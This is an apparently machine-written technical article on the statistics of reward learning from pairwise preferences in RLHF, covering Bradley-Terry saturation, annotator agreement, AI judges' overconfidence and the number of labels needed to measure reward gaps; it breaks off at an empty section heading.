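# Skewed human preferences in reward learning and the statistical cost of near-deterministic comparisons

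## How do comparisons between answers become a reward function?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A judge reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward function, which gives every answer a number, and then train the language model to write answers with high numbers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set out what became the standard recipe, and ChatGPT was later trained with nearly the same method. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to September 2026, places it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.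 In many current datasets the judge is a language model, which costs less per pick and doesn't change the mathematics.

Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one or to score each on a consistent scale. But a choice doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, so researchers have to estimate that from how often judges make the same choice. This is hard when comparisons are one-sided, meaning that nearly every judge would pick the same answer. An answer that wins 99 times in 100 and one that wins 999 times in 1,000 look almost the same in the data, although the standard model gives them very different rewards.

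### From a click to a probability

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that office-holders change, so the user should check a current source. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer.

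Each training record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but usually not whether the judge hesitated. Lambert describes an early labelling interface with an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the developers still reduced the ratings to a win or loss before fitting the reward. "Chosen" also means only that the judge preferred the answer to the alternative on the screen, and both answers may be wrong.

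For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, because ranking several at once is quicker. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. With some 33,000 prompts, this produced a large dataset, but it was less varied than one with the same number of independent pairs because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. The reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate observations.

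To get from picks to numbers, one needs an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way of rating tournament players. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and supposes that

P(judge picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

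The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. Judges therefore split evenly between two answers with equal rewards. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives the logarithm of the odds, so if a judge picks y₁ with probability p, the gap is log(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability of choosing the better answer | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
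| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

As the reward gap between two answers grows, each further increase of the same size raises the choice probability by less. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%, an increase of 23 percentage points. The step from 1 to 2 adds 15 points, the step from 2 to 3 adds 7, and the step from 4 to 5 adds about 1. This flattening is called saturation. In the table, going from 99% to 99.9% takes a larger increase in the reward gap (2.31) than going from 50% to 90% (2.20).

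*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the sigmoid from an assumption about noise. The judge perceives each answer's reward with a random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors follow a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, the result is exactly a sigmoid. Normally distributed errors would give a similar curve in the middle but a different one at the ends. A 99.9% preference implies a reward gap 6.3 times that of a 75% preference under Gumbel errors, but only about 4.6 times under normal errors. The size of a large gap therefore depends partly on a modelling convention that few datasets could test.

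The model also requires gaps between answers to add up. If judges prefer A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 9 to 1. Real judges may not follow this rule, and may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that even in such cases, fitting with enough data finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, giving most weight to the pairs that appear most often in the dataset.

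Pooling judges also hides whether they are noisy or disagree with one another. Suppose 90 of 100 judges pick GPT-4's answer. Each of the 100 might have had a 90% chance of picking it, or 90 might always pick it and 10 never. The fitted gap is 2.20 either way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore argues that a pooled reward is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on whom the developers sampled and which loss function they chose. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so some mixture of noise and real disagreement is normal.

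### Fitting the reward

Developers choose the rewards that make the observed picks most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. In practice they minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over the dataset. For a single pair with many judgements the answer can be worked out by hand. Let n judges compare the two presidents' names, let k of them pick Ramaphosa, and write Δ for the gap. The log-likelihood is k log σ(Δ) + (n − k) log(1 − σ(Δ)), and its slope is k − nσ(Δ). The slope is zero when σ(Δ) = k/n, so the best estimate is the gap at which the predicted probability equals the observed share. With 90 picks out of 100 that is log 9, or 2.20. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generators that covers RLHF in passing, puts the general case the same way: training moves the predicted win rates until they match the human ones.

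Language-model datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of one pair, and most pairs get only one. The frequencies therefore have to be estimated by pooling information across similar pairs, which the reward model does. It is normally a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so a pick about South Africa also shifts the rewards of similar answers to other questions. In the simplest case, described by Liu and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The gap between two answers' rewards is then the same weighted sum of the differences in their features, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on those differences. A feature that has the same value in both answers drops out, so the comparison provides no information about its weight.

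Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so rewards of 1.0 and 3.2 predict the same choices as 101.0 and 103.2. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts cannot by themselves show that a good answer to one question deserves more reward than a good answer to another. OpenAI fixed the offset by convention, shifting the rewards until answers written by its contractors averaged zero. Doubling all rewards, by contrast, would turn a 75% preference into a 90% one, so the judges' choices constrain the size of the gaps between rewards, as long as judges disagree often enough to reveal it.

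A single pick changes the fit more when the current reward model gave it a lower probability. The slope of the loss for one pick is one minus that probability, so a pick given 75% has a slope of 0.25, and one given 99% has a slope of 0.01. Once a reward model has learned that Ramaphosa beats Zuma, further judges who agree barely change it.

### From the reward to a trained model

The next step is to train the language model, or policy, to earn high reward. Pure maximization works badly, since the reward is only a fit to limited data and the policy can wander off to odd answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt the trained policy π should maximize

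average reward − β × D(π, π_ref).

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* back in. For any policy π the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so nothing beats π = π*.

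Suppose the reference policy could choose only between the two answers about South Africa and wrote "Zuma" 80% of the time. With a reward gap of 2.20 and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 9, from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 4, and the trained policy writes it 69% of the time. Halving β to 0.5 multiplies the odds by 81 and brings the share to 95%. Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to both rewards, but this doesn't affect the trained policy because the constant cancels in Z(x). An error in the gap does affect the policy, because the multiplier depends exponentially on the gap. At β = 1, mistaking a 99.9% preference for a 99% one changes the multiplier from 999 to 99.

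Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning, sampling answers and making the well-rewarded ones likelier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets there without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

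The awkward last term is the same for both answers to a prompt and vanishes from the gap. The gap is thus something one can read off the model's own probabilities, and the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(β log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x))).

In the example, a policy whose odds have moved from 1:4 to 9:4 has an implied reward gap of log 9, the same 2.20. DPO still fits a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, using the policy in place of a reward model, so the sigmoid still saturates. Its loss also constrains only the difference between the two answers. Lambert notes that training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one faster, and that the freed probability may go to answers no judge has seen. He reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, though it remains widely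 used because it is simple.

### Fixed datasets and new comparisons

In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before training begins, typically with both answers drawn from the reference policy. In online RLHF, they collect new ones during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe the basic loop: train a policy on the comparisons so far, draw a prompt, sample two answers from the current policy, have a judge pick one, add the pair to the dataset and repeat. An online learner can get comparisons for kinds of answer that an offline dataset lacks and so can teach little about, and it can also influence which answers are compared with each other. InstructGPT fell somewhere between the two, since most of its comparisons used answers from models trained by imitation and some used answers from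 models that had already been through RLHF.

Theorists had studied a simpler form of the online problem before it was applied to language models. *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) describes the ordinary bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. Its regret is the total reward it lost by not picking the best option every time. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one won. According to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the usual regret for this setting averages the shortfall of the two picks, so a round adds no regret only if the learner compares the best option with itself, which gives it no information. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that, under suitable ordering assumptions,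 the best achievable regret for K options over n rounds grows as (K/Δ) log n, where Δ is the smallest margin above one half in the probability that one option beats another.

These classical results measure an option's shortfall from the best one in probability, while Chen and colleagues measure it in reward. The two measures diverge when comparisons are one-sided. If an option loses to the best one 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, its shortfall rises from 0.49 to 0.499 in probability, but from 4.60 to 6.91 in reward.

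One-sided comparisons cause three problems. First, they make the estimate of a reward gap less precise, because each near-certain pick carries little Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down a quantity. Second, they limit the range of rewards that the data can support. If every judge picks the same answer, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the fitted gap is infinite unless something outside the data limits it. Third, telling two close answers apart takes more judgements when each is compared with a much worse one. Two good answers whose rewards are 5 and 6 above a poor answer's would beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, a difference that takes thousands of judgements to see. The better of the two would win 73% of direct comparisons with the other.

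## Where do one-sided preferences come from, and how common are they?

The harm from saturation depends on how often nearly all judges would pick the same answer. Chen and colleagues write that one answer commonly dominates another in practice, for example when a question has a single correct solution, but they don't measure how often. Published figures on annotator agreement allow a rough estimate. In ordinary chat data, the average comparison is far from one-sided, although a sizeable minority may be. When people can check answers against facts, they usually agree almost unanimously. Developers also make their data more one-sided by how they pair answers and combine votes.

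### One-sided preferences and one-sided records

If a pair of answers has only one label, the chosen answer has won 100% of the recorded comparisons, whether judges in general would split 99 to 1 or 55 to 45. The record is therefore one-sided even when the preference is nearly even. Several annotators judged each pair in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, but in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained on one combined label per pair.

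A single vote also leaves disputes unresolved. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares AI judges with users who each voted once on a pair of answers. In 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, three AI judges all contradicted the user, compared with the 3.5% expected if the judges' disagreements with users had been independent of one another. With one vote per pair, it is impossible to tell whether the AI judges share a bias or some users picked an answer that most readers would reject.

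Collecting a few more labels per pair gives limited help, because judges can all agree even when the underlying preference is not one-sided. If each judge has a 75% chance of picking the better answer, three judges are unanimous 44% of the time, and ten are unanimous 6% of the time. Few datasets have ten judges per pair. Because most have too few to estimate a probability, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, had an AI model label pairs while playing different personas. The Community Alignment dataset is a partial exception, since at least ten people judged the same answers for about 2,600 of its prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected its 233,319 comparisons in five countries.

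### What makes comparisons one-sided?

Judges rarely disagree on some questions. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks, using criteria such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. Pairs of human raters reached the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time. They were rating single answers, but a judge choosing between an answer that passes such a check and one that fails it would rarely hesitate. Agreement is much lower on matters of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two annotators judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

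Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak one's also makes preferences one-sided, much as asking a factual question does. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) took the two answers to each prompt from different models, using a pool of 17 that ranged from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. How one-sided the preferences are depends on the size of the mismatch. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 picked normal answers over deliberately unhelpful ones almost every time. On pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally when rating answers one by one, its choice matched a stored reference score 66% of the time if the quality gap was small and 94% if it was large.

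Online training can produce the same mismatch. Some algorithms draw one answer from the model in training and the other from the reference policy. As the trained model improves, it wins nearly every comparison, even when its answer is well short of the best one available. The problem also occurs outside language models. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop that asks customers whether to buy or skip a recommended product. Customers skip almost everything, so it is hard to tell from their choices which products they dislike most.

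Developers sometimes choose extreme pairs on purpose. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt. UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written ratings, has four answers for nearly every prompt, but HelpSteer2 has only two, which left no choice of pair. Suppose answer quality follows a normal distribution and two random answers differ by 1.10 on average, which corresponds to a 75% preference. The best and worst of four answers then differ by 2.0 on average (88%), and the best and worst of 100 by 4.9 (99%). The real gaps will be smaller if the ratings used to find the extremes are noisy.

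Majority voting exaggerates existing preferences. If three annotators each have a 75% chance of picking the better answer, the majority picks it 84% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority's choices would learn a reward gap of 1.69 between the two answers, instead of the 1.10 it would learn from individual votes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, a model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for a model trained on all the individual labels. Those probabilities correspond to gaps of 1.3 and 0.7. On HelpSteer2 the difference was much smaller, 75% against 72%.

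Filtering also makes preferences look more one-sided. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) kept the three most similar ratings of each pair, removed the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and then left out another 22% whose average rating rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This filtering removes careless labels, but it also removes the pairs on which reasonable people differ. The majority judgment can also depend on which annotators the developers keep. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped annotators who answered inconsistently, and the majority judgment about harmfulness changed on 18.6% of prompts. They think people probably do hold stable preferences between clearly better and clearly worse answers, and that preferences are unstable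 mainly on questions of value.

### How strongly do human judges agree?

An agreement rate can be converted to a reward gap if all pairs in a dataset are alike. Two judges who each pick the better answer with probability p agree when both pick it or both reject it, so their agreement rate is a = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, which gives the gap as before. The table applies this to the rates above, to the 73% reported for InstructGPT's contractors in 2022, and to the 71% in *GDPval* (2025), for which experts compared work from their own occupations and spent an average of over an hour on each comparison.

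| What the judges assessed | Agreement | Implied choice probability | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument is more persuasive | 56% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Which piece of professional work is better (GDPval) | 71% | 82% | 1.5 |
| Which chat answer is better (InstructGPT) | 73% | 84% | 1.7 |
| Whether an answer passes a factual check | 99.8% | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The last row is based on pass-or-fail verdicts treated as choices, so it indicates only how consistent judges can be when the facts determine the answer.

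Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, and an average agreement rate doesn't show the mix. InstructGPT's 73% could come from a gap of about 1.7 on every pair, or from contractors being unanimous on 46% of pairs and picking at random on the other 54%. In the second case, nearly half the data would be completely one-sided.

Repeated labels on the same pair help a little in estimating how common one-sided preferences are. Leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, before NVIDIA's filtering. Most disagreements came from taste, such as how long an answer should be, or from unclear prompts, and relatively few were mistakes. Most pairs in both datasets therefore drew no serious disagreement, but they are not necessarily one-sided in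 the sense that matters here, because four annotators who each had a 90% chance of picking the better answer would all pick it 66% of the time. In a newer dataset, *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators gave the same label to 39% of items, but they had four labels to choose from, and random guessing would have produced 6%.

Some datasets also record how strongly annotators preferred an answer. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA asked them to call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not choose a tie, a rule inspired by Anthropic's early dialogue data and Meta's Llama 2. After averaging, 22% of pairs were tied, 33% had a slight preference and 45% a stronger one. HelpSteer3-Preference used the same scale for 40,476 pairs, and about 6% of its training data are ties. Its ratings for general, scientific and coding questions cluster around "better" for one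 answer or the other, while those for multilingual questions cluster around zero, the midpoint of the scale.

It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the answers themselves. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that one annotation company, Scale AI, may have trained its staff to give firm judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Neither explanation fits every subset, because Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2, where ratings peak at zero, and the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones.

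Strength ratings probably track the size of the gap between two responses, but the HelpSteer3 data can't show whether a rating of "much better" means that 99% of judges would agree. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator's vote on each HelpSteer3 pair and checked it against the others. When the others agreed on a direction but rated the preference as weak, the remaining annotator sided with them 96% of the time. When they rated it as stronger, the remaining annotator sided with them in all 3,929 votes. NVIDIA's filter guaranteed this second result. It removed every pair whose three closest ratings lay more than two points apart, and because the scale has no zero, a vote against someone who said "better" is at least three points away.

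### Are AI judges more extreme than people?

AI judges' choices can be one-sided where people's are not. A model that runs without randomness gives the same verdict each time it sees the same input, so a hundred repeats produce a 100-to-0 record however close the two answers are in quality. Even with some randomness, the verdicts may not vary. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude each judged a scenario about a doctor and gender stereotypes 840 times and gave the same judgement every time. Among people, 79% gave that judgement. This was a moral judgement on a scenario, though, and comparisons of two answers might vary more.

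Landesberg studied a case closer to this one, the probabilities that an AI judge assigned to replying "A" or "B" on 490 pairs of answers. Most were above 80% or below 20%. In the group where the probability of "A" averaged 98%, the reference score favoured A in only 61% of pairs. These percentages correspond to reward gaps of 3.9 and 0.4. The judge was less overconfident when asked to state a probability in words. Its highest estimates averaged 88%, and A was the better answer in 76% of those cases. The reference was a stored score, not a count of human votes, so the comparison shows that the judge was overconfident but not exactly how people would have split.

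Studies with several human judgements per pair suggest that AI judges' verdicts often fail to reflect disagreement among people. On 961 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found at best a weak correlation between the spread of an AI judge's verdicts and the spread of human ones. In MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner for 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. Reward models can also be overconfident, so *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated the choice probabilities of publicly available ones before using them.

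Polling several AI judges only partly solves this, since they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence of a one-sided preference than it looks.

AI judges are not always decisive, however. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four models compared passages for their relevance to a search query and changed their verdict in roughly 24% to 45% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the passages. Such a judge may answer consistently when the order is fixed but have no real preference between the passages. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could also decline to choose, and most of them differed from human annotators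 mainly by hedging where the humans had picked a side. How extreme an AI judge appears therefore depends a good deal on the format of the question, and developers who train on its labels may be fitting a reward range that comes partly from that format.

### How large is the reward range?

The reward range R is the largest gap between any two answers, so it is bigger than the average gaps in the table, which lie between about 0.7 and 1.7 for open-ended chat. Suppose the worst answer is four steps below the best, and judges prefer the better answer 75% of the time at each step. The gaps then add up to an R of 4.4, and judges would pick the best answer over the worst 99% of the time. A range of 3 to 5 seems plausible for answers written by reasonably capable models. It would be larger if the set of possible answers included gibberish, which almost any judge would rank below almost anything else.

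For tasks with checkable answers, R is probably 7 or more. The 99.8% agreement on factual checks implies a gap of 6.9, and the true gap could be much higher because occasional rater mistakes limit measured agreement. If the amount of data a learning method needs grows as e^R, it needs about 20 times as much data when R is 7 as when R is 4.

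## How many comparisons does it take to measure a reward gap or separate two good answers?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, how precisely a set of labels measures a reward gap depends on the number of labels and on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a judge picks the better answer. This product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, about 0.01 when the better answer wins 99% of the time, and about 0.001 when it wins 99.9% of the time. The number of labels needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), so it grows exponentially with the gap.

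### The information in one label

The first thing that matters is how fast the choice probability changes with the gap, which is the slope of the sigmoid. Differentiating σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) gives

σ′(t) = e^(−t)/(1 + e^(−t))² = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)),

so the slope at a gap where the better answer wins with probability p is p(1 − p). It shrinks towards zero as the sigmoid saturates.

The second is how much the picks vary by chance, and it has the same formula. If one counts a pick for the better answer as 1 and a pick for the other as 0, a single pick has variance p(1 − p). The share of wins over n independent labels then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope turns an error in the win rate into an error in the gap:

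standard error of the gap ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n) / (p(1 − p)) = 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

Chen and colleagues attribute the exponential number of labels that earlier online algorithms need to this division by the slope. Labels vary less when one answer nearly always wins, but the slope shrinks faster. When the win rate rises from 50% to 99%, its standard error falls to a fifth of what it was and the slope falls to a twenty-fifth. The standard error of the reward gap therefore grows fivefold, and bringing it back down takes 25 times as many labels.

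Statisticians call p(1 − p) the Fisher information of one label about the gap. It is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood, and that slope is 1 − σ(Δ) if the judge picks the better answer and −σ(Δ) if not. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, no unbiased estimate from n labels can have a variance below 1/(n p(1 − p)), and maximum likelihood approaches that limit as n grows. A better method of fitting the same labels would therefore gain little unless it also used other information.

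For a standard error of 0.5, the formula requires n = 4/(p(1 − p)) labels.

| Probability of choosing the better answer | Reward gap | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 | Expected picks for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 21 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 44 | 4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 404 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 4,004 | 4 |

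The last column helps explain the others. For one-sided pairs, the estimate depends almost entirely on the few judges who pick the worse answer, and reaching this precision takes about four of them. At 99.9%, only one judge in 1,000 picks the worse answer, so finding four takes about 4,000 labels.

A standard error of 0.5 is a loose target. When judges prefer the better answer 99% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the reward gap runs from 3.6 to 5.6. If a developer trained on a value from that interval with β = 1, training would multiply the odds of the better answer by 37 to 264, depending on the value. The formula is also a large-sample approximation. Even with 404 labels, there is a 1.7% chance that every judge picks the same answer, in which case the likelihood has no finite maximum.

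The inverse of the information has a simple form:

1/(p(1 − p)) = e^Δ + 2 + e^(−Δ).

Beyond a gap of about 3, the first term dominates, and each further unit of gap multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly 2.7. Theorists usually summarize this with a constant called κ (kappa). *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines κ as the largest inverse slope over all the comparisons a learner could make. With a reward range of R, κ can be as large as e^R + 2 + e^(−R), which is 57 for R = 4 and 1,099 for R = 7.

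κ describes the worst pair, and most pairs may be far better. In the earlier example of five answers, each preferred to the next by 75% of judges, R is 4.4 and κ is 83. Comparisons between neighbours nevertheless have an inverse slope of only 5.3. A guarantee written in terms of κ treats every label as if it came from the most one-sided pair possible, so it can overstate the labels that a sensible dataset requires.

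The same weighting applies when a reward model shares what it learns between prompts. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* models rewards as weighted sums of features, and each comparison adds to the precision of the fitted weights in proportion to the variance of its choice. If a feature such as factual accuracy also distinguishes closer pairs on other prompts, the model can learn that feature's weight from those pairs, but this doesn't make the label on a one-sided pair more informative.

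### Comparing two good answers through a weak one

Take again the two good answers with rewards of 6 and 5 and the weak one with a reward of 0. Against the weak answer they win σ(6) = 99.75% and σ(5) = 99.33% of the time, so someone who sees only those contests has to detect a difference of 0.42 percentage points. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success, the standard formula gives the number of labels for each good answer:

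n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.00247 + 0.00665) / 0.00422² ≈ 4,000.

That makes about 8,000 labels in total, 4,000 for each good answer. The better answer loses about 10 of its comparisons and the other loses about 27, so which one ranks higher depends on those 37 losses. The remaining 99.5% of the labels favour the good answers.

If judges compare the two good answers directly, the gap is 1 and the better one wins 73.1% of the time. The question is then whether its win rate differs from one half:

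n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.731 × 0.269))² / 0.231² ≈ 35.

The direct comparison thus takes less than a two-hundredth of the labels. Opponents of intermediate quality fall in between.

| Reward of the opponent | Win rates of the two good answers | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% and 99.3% | 8,000 |
| 2 | 98.2% and 95.3% | 1,140 |
| 4 | 88.1% and 73.1% | 210 |
| 5.5 | 62.2% and 37.8% | 120 |
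| None: direct comparison | 73.1% for the better one | 35 |

An opponent that is far too strong is just as unhelpful. If its reward is 11, the two good answers win 0.7% and 0.2% of the time, and the calculation again gives 8,000 labels.

Two good answers also take more labels to separate when their rewards are closer, for a separate reason. The slope of the sigmoid at zero is 1/4, so an answer that is ahead by a small amount δ wins about ½ + δ/4 of direct comparisons. Detecting that lead takes about 31/δ² labels, or 3,100 for δ = 0.1, and choosing a different opponent doesn't reduce this number. Comparing each good answer with a third one whose reward differs by about g multiplies the total by about e^g + 2 + e^(−g). For good answers with rewards of 5.1 and 5 and a weak one at 0, the multiplier is about 158 and the total is close to 500,000 labels.

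Needing on the order of 1/δ² comparisons is often tolerable, because a learner that confuses two answers 0.1 apart loses only 0.1 of reward. Comparing answers with a weak opponent is more harmful because it also hides differences that matter. The two good answers in the main example differ by a full unit, and nearly three in four judges would prefer the better one in a direct comparison.

Benchmarks that rank language models run into the same problem. Many avoid comparing every pair of models by comparing each model with a single fixed one, called the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of 750 prompts, with AI judges picking the winners. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat all 21 others on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank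 the other models.

This made the rankings worse. The researchers compared the ranking each anchor produced with the one obtained from all pairs, using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, τ was 0.82 with o3 as the anchor and 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Very weak anchors also produced poor rankings. Agreement with human rankings was lower throughout, at 0.32 for o3 and 0.58 for the best anchor.

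Don-Yehiya and colleagues also counted how often two models received different verdicts against the same anchor, since only those prompts are informative about which model is better. This happened on 45% of prompts with o3 as the anchor and 61% with the best anchor. A one-sided test with 80% power needs 617 informative prompts to detect that one model wins 55% of them. That requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 and 1,010 with the best anchor, but the benchmark has only 750. The loss is smaller than in the example with rewards of 6, 5 and 0, because o3 did not dominate on every prompt.

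### When do intermediate answers help?

Comparing two similar answers through a much weaker one works poorly, but answers of intermediate quality can help measure the reward gap between a very good answer and a very bad one. People almost always choose the good answer when they compare the two directly, which makes the gap hard to measure. The gaps between answers of neighbouring quality each take few comparisons to measure, and they add up to the full gap.

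Measured directly with n labels, a gap of R has a variance of (e^R + 2 + e^(−R))/n. Now suppose that intermediate answers divide it into R steps of one unit each, and that the steps share the same n labels. Each step gets n/R labels. The information per label at a gap of 1 is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so each step has a variance of R/(0.197n). The errors are independent, so the variances of the R steps add up to

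R²/(0.197n).

At R = 10, the chain's variance is 509/n, compared with 22,028/n for the direct measurement. With 1,000 labels, the chain has a standard error of about 0.7. The direct comparison would probably yield no finite estimate, since all 1,000 labels would agree about 96% of the time.

The variance is smallest when each step is about 2.4 units long, rather than one unit. At that length, the better answer wins about 92% of the time. For steps of length h, the variance is (R²/n) × (e^h + 2 + e^(−h))/h². Shorter steps make each label more informative, but more steps are needed and the errors from each step add up. The next table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 1.

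| Gap to measure | Directly | In steps of 1 | In the best number of equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 (1 step) |
| 5 | 150 | 127 | 57 (2 steps) |
| 7 | 1,099 | 249 | 112 (3 steps) |
| 10 | 22,028 | 509 | 228 (4 steps) |

Comparing each answer with a single answer halfway between them in reward is more efficient than comparing the two directly only when their reward gap exceeds about 3.3. At that gap, the better answer wins 96.5% of direct comparisons.

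The calculation assumes that intermediate answers exist and that developers can find them. Finding them already requires a rough idea of their rewards. The calculation also assumes that the reward gaps between successive answers add up to the full gap, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. If real judges don't follow that rule, the chain measures something slightly different from the direct comparison, and more labels won't remove the discrepancy.

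### How the whole set of comparisons determines the error

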